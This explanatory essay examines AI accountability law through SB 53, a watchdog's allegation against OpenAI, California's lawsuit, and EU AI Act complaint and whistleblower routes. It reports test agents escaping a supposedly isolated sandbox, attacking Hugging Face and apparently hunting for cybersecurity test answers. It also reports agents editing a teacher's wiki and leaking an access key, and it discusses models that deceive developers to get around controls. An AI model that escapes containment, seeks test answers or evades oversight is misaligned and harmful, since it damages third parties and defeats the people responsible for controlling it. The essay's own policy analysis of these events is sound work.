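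A disaster could also hit people who have never used the company's products. OpenAI's agents already affected some such people on a small scale in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, leaving links there to help each other with tasks. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested one news page tens of thousands of times and left a person's access key in a log that anyone could read. Such people may have a claim if they lost money, but the teacher would first have to find out whose agents they were, and any loss is probably too small to justify the cost of a lawyer.

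Employees know the most about whether a company keeps its promises, but a breach usually doesn't harm them unless the company retaliates when they complain. They need a right to report breaches that didn't harm them, and protection from retaliation afterwards.

Watchdog groups can spend weeks comparing a company's promises with what it publishes and, unlike employees, don't risk losing a job there. But they can't see what the company doesn't publish and rarely have standing to sue, so they ask officials to act. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asking him to revisit the agreement that had let OpenAI complete its change to a for-profit structure (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). Bonta is not obliged to act on such a letter.

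Attorneys general can sue on behalf of the public without waiting for an injured plaintiff, and they can demand documents before suing. But they choose their cases, and they may hesitate to sue a company that helps their state's finances. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, investment in the AI industry helped turn California's multi-billion-dollar budget deficit into a surplus, and half of that investment was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless eventually sued OpenAI.

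### What SB 53 requires

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a developer makes an important change to its framework, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

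The law also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Users, competitors and watchdog groups can send him evidence, but they have no complaint right, because he doesn't have to investigate or reply.

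Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents to the office. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. This confidentiality may encourage frank reporting, but customers won't learn from the summaries which developers had incidents.

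SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

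Critics of SB 53 can fairly object that it provides no systematic check on whether developers comply. If a framework promises twelve tests and the developer runs eleven, a careful reader can spot the shortfall in an accurate report. But if the report falsely lists twelve, probably only the staff know. No inspector checks the test records, so the state depends on employees to come forward. Illinois's compulsory audits should catch some such breaches, but California has no equivalent.

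### The Midas Project's allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place safeguards that its own framework required for the release, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

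These safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project thought the framework required them for any model with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI thought it required them only when that risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

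The choice between the two readings matters only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, because if the model had it, OpenAI needed the safeguards on either reading. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that internal experts agreed. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

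A framework can deal with this kind of uncertainty by requiring the safeguards unless tests rule out the dangerous ability, or by requiring them only after tests have found it. A company that can't measure the ability would have to add the safeguards under the first rule, but could release the model without them under the second. If the framework doesn't specify either rule, the company will be tempted to follow the second.

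OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by rewriting the framework before the release, which SB 53 allows. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called a violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the current version and communicates honestly about it.

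This freedom makes the law easy to comply with but limits what a complaint can achieve. Even if the Midas Project was right, OpenAI could have removed the requirement for future models by publishing a clearer sentence and a justification. The public would at least have learned that the company was promising less.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would not confirm or deny whether it was investigating. Secrecy can protect evidence and companies that have done nothing wrong, but it is less useful once an investigation is over. If the office had to publish a short decision on each serious complaint, OpenAI could clear its name or correct its mistake, and other developers would learn how the state interprets similar wording. SB 53 doesn't require the office to publish such decisions.

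### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a sandbox that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents running on the models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the state's estimate that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and appeared to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to KQED, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

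The attack suggests that SB 53's reporting rules leave out some serious warning signs. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so data theft alone would not qualify. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute whether an escape from a hacking test meets those conditions.

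In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the law to require more than reporting. The company proposed that developers, including its competitors, should have to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements.

Other states' attorneys general, including Iowa's (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), wrote in a public letter on 4 August that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its testing environment was secure. They called on the company to stop the tests until it could show that they were safe, and to protect employees from retaliation if they reported harm, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. The letter put pressure on OpenAI, but California's investigation gave Bonta the power to demand documents, and he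 served the company with a subpoena on 30 September.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company that develops the models. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two kinds of claim.

The state's first claim is that OpenAI deceived its customers and the public, in breach of the Unfair Competition Law. The company had said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. According to the state, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state also alleges that the company failed to follow its internal policies.

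This claim could make OpenAI's voluntary assurances enforceable, but the state will have to show what the company promised and why the promise was misleading. The meaning of a word like "robust" is open to argument. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) mentions testimony to Congress by METR and other evaluators that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or restrain them with written instructions. OpenAI might argue that its monitoring was normal for the industry. The state could reply that customers would not have understood "robust" to mean that.

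The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. California argues that companies, public bodies and people online stand to lose more from unsafe testing than society gains from it, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Promising less can reduce a company's exposure to deception claims but not to nuisance claims, which do not depend on any promise. Californian courts have accepted nuisance claims over dangerous products, including one against companies that had promoted lead paint, but applying nuisance law to software tests would extend it further.

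The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so the state can sometimes use it to enforce other statutes. But IBTimes UK reports that the allegations under this claim are misleading statements and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and it mentions no breach of SB 53. The case may therefore not address the Midas Project's question about how to read a safety framework.

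### What the state wants from the court

The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants the company to return money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations, and pay up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as one violation. If the court counted 80 incidents and held both named defendants liable for each, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. With a million misled users, the same formula gives $5 billion. Both figures are maximums, and a judge could impose much less.

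A court order could affect OpenAI's behaviour more than a small penalty would, because the court could require particular safeguards during testing and punish the company for disobeying. OpenAI said after the attack that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. An order could make measures like these legally binding, much as the Federal Trade Commission's orders did with some of Facebook's privacy promises.

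### The dispute over what OpenAI disclosed

California alleges that OpenAI has obstructed the state's investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered the subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications about selected incidents. The state says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

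OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the state, it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. These figures come from the company's own reports, and many of the incidents may have been minor. An agent opening a forbidden web page could count the same as one breaking into a hospital's database. Without details, neither the state nor the public can tell how serious the undisclosed incidents were.

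OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. He also pointed to the company's stronger safeguards and to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

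The complaint about being singled out has some basis. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their AI systems broke into places they shouldn't have. But other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI's statements about its own safeguards were accurate.

A better argument for OpenAI is that the lawsuit could lead other developers to keep fewer records or publish less. NPR reports that California used OpenAI's own disclosures to build its case, and the figure of 80 incidents also came from the company. The state could reduce this risk by being more lenient about the incidents that OpenAI promptly disclosed than about the 50 or more that it allegedly kept from the public. It would also help if developers that stayed silent faced similar investigations, so that silence was no safer than disclosure.

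As of November, no court had ruled on California's allegations that OpenAI broke the law and created a nuisance. The attorney general's office is still looking for evidence. OpenAI's employees probably have the best information, but the office has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on teams responsible for safety and for making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports both sides' accounts.

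Balesni said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack. According to Korbak, OpenAI cited the way Korbak had communicated with METR as the reason, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

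The three researchers called the stated reasons pretexts and alleged that OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. They warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to do the same.

OpenAI denied this. It said each of the three had more than once broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators and preserving people's ability to monitor what models do.

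These accounts are hard to judge from outside. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information, and safety researchers can break confidentiality rules like anyone else. But an employer that wanted to silence a critic could choose a rule that many people break and enforce it only against that critic. To tell which happened, an independent reviewer would need to know what the researchers disclosed, what the policies allowed, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did similar things. METR, which might know part of the answer, declined to comment.

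SB 53 might not have protected the researchers even if they were fired for talking to METR. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. An employee who gives METR a document about a skipped test could have less protection than one who sends the same document to the attorney general. An employee might reasonably prefer METR anyway, because its researchers would understand the document and could look into the problem the same week.

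Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, because colleagues don't know exactly what the three did wrong. Suppose 20 employees know about a broken promise, and each has a 10% chance of telling an evaluator. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one speaks falls to 33%. If only two people know, it falls from 19% to 4%. These figures assume that employees decide independently, but in practice one person's silence may encourage another's.

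Companies and evaluators could reduce this fear by agreeing in writing on what employees may tell evaluators and how. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI does almost the opposite by preventing Apollo from talking freely with staff who aren't on the approved list. Clear written permission would also protect the company, since an employee who went beyond it could not plausibly claim to have misunderstood the rules.

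### Complaints and whistleblowing under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives outsiders a broader right to complain than SB 53 does, but the right is narrowest for the models that could do the most damage. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks whether products follow the rules. Complainants don't have to be victims. The authority must take the complaint into account in its monitoring and handle it under a dedicated procedure, but the Act doesn't guarantee complainants an investigation of their case or compensation.

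The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 89, only "downstream providers", the companies that build these models into their own products, have a specific right to complain. The complaint must describe the facts, identify the rules the developer may have broken and explain why.

A downstream provider, like a jam maker that sells to a supermarket, may fear retaliation if it complains. Its whole product may rely on one developer's model, and the developer could cut off access or offer worse terms. The provider also has little reason to complain about a risk to strangers if the model works well for its own customers. A watchdog group would be more willing to complain, but it can only pass its findings to the AI Office, with no assurance that the office will act. A scientific panel of independent experts can send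 the office a formal alert about a dangerous model, so persuading the panel may be the group's best chance of getting a response.

Employees have a more direct route, an online tool that the AI Office opened in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report suspected breaches anonymously and in any official EU language. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as current employees, so it protects more people than SB 53's special protection for safety staff.

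The directive normally requires national authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently, and tell the whistleblower within three months, or six in justified cases, what they have done or plan to do. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it acted for another reason. The directive can also protect an employee who goes public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger.

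These routes cover breaches of the AI Act, not all broken promises. A developer's promise to run an extra test matters to the AI Office only if the Act requires the test, or if the developer relies on the promise to show that it complies. For example, a developer that has signed the EU's code of practice may be relying on the safety framework it wrote under that code.

A researcher in San Francisco can send the EU's AI Office a report about her employer's models, which the office can use to investigate. But if the company then fires her, she will probably have to rely on American law, because the EU's whistleblower directive works through the national laws and courts of EU countries.
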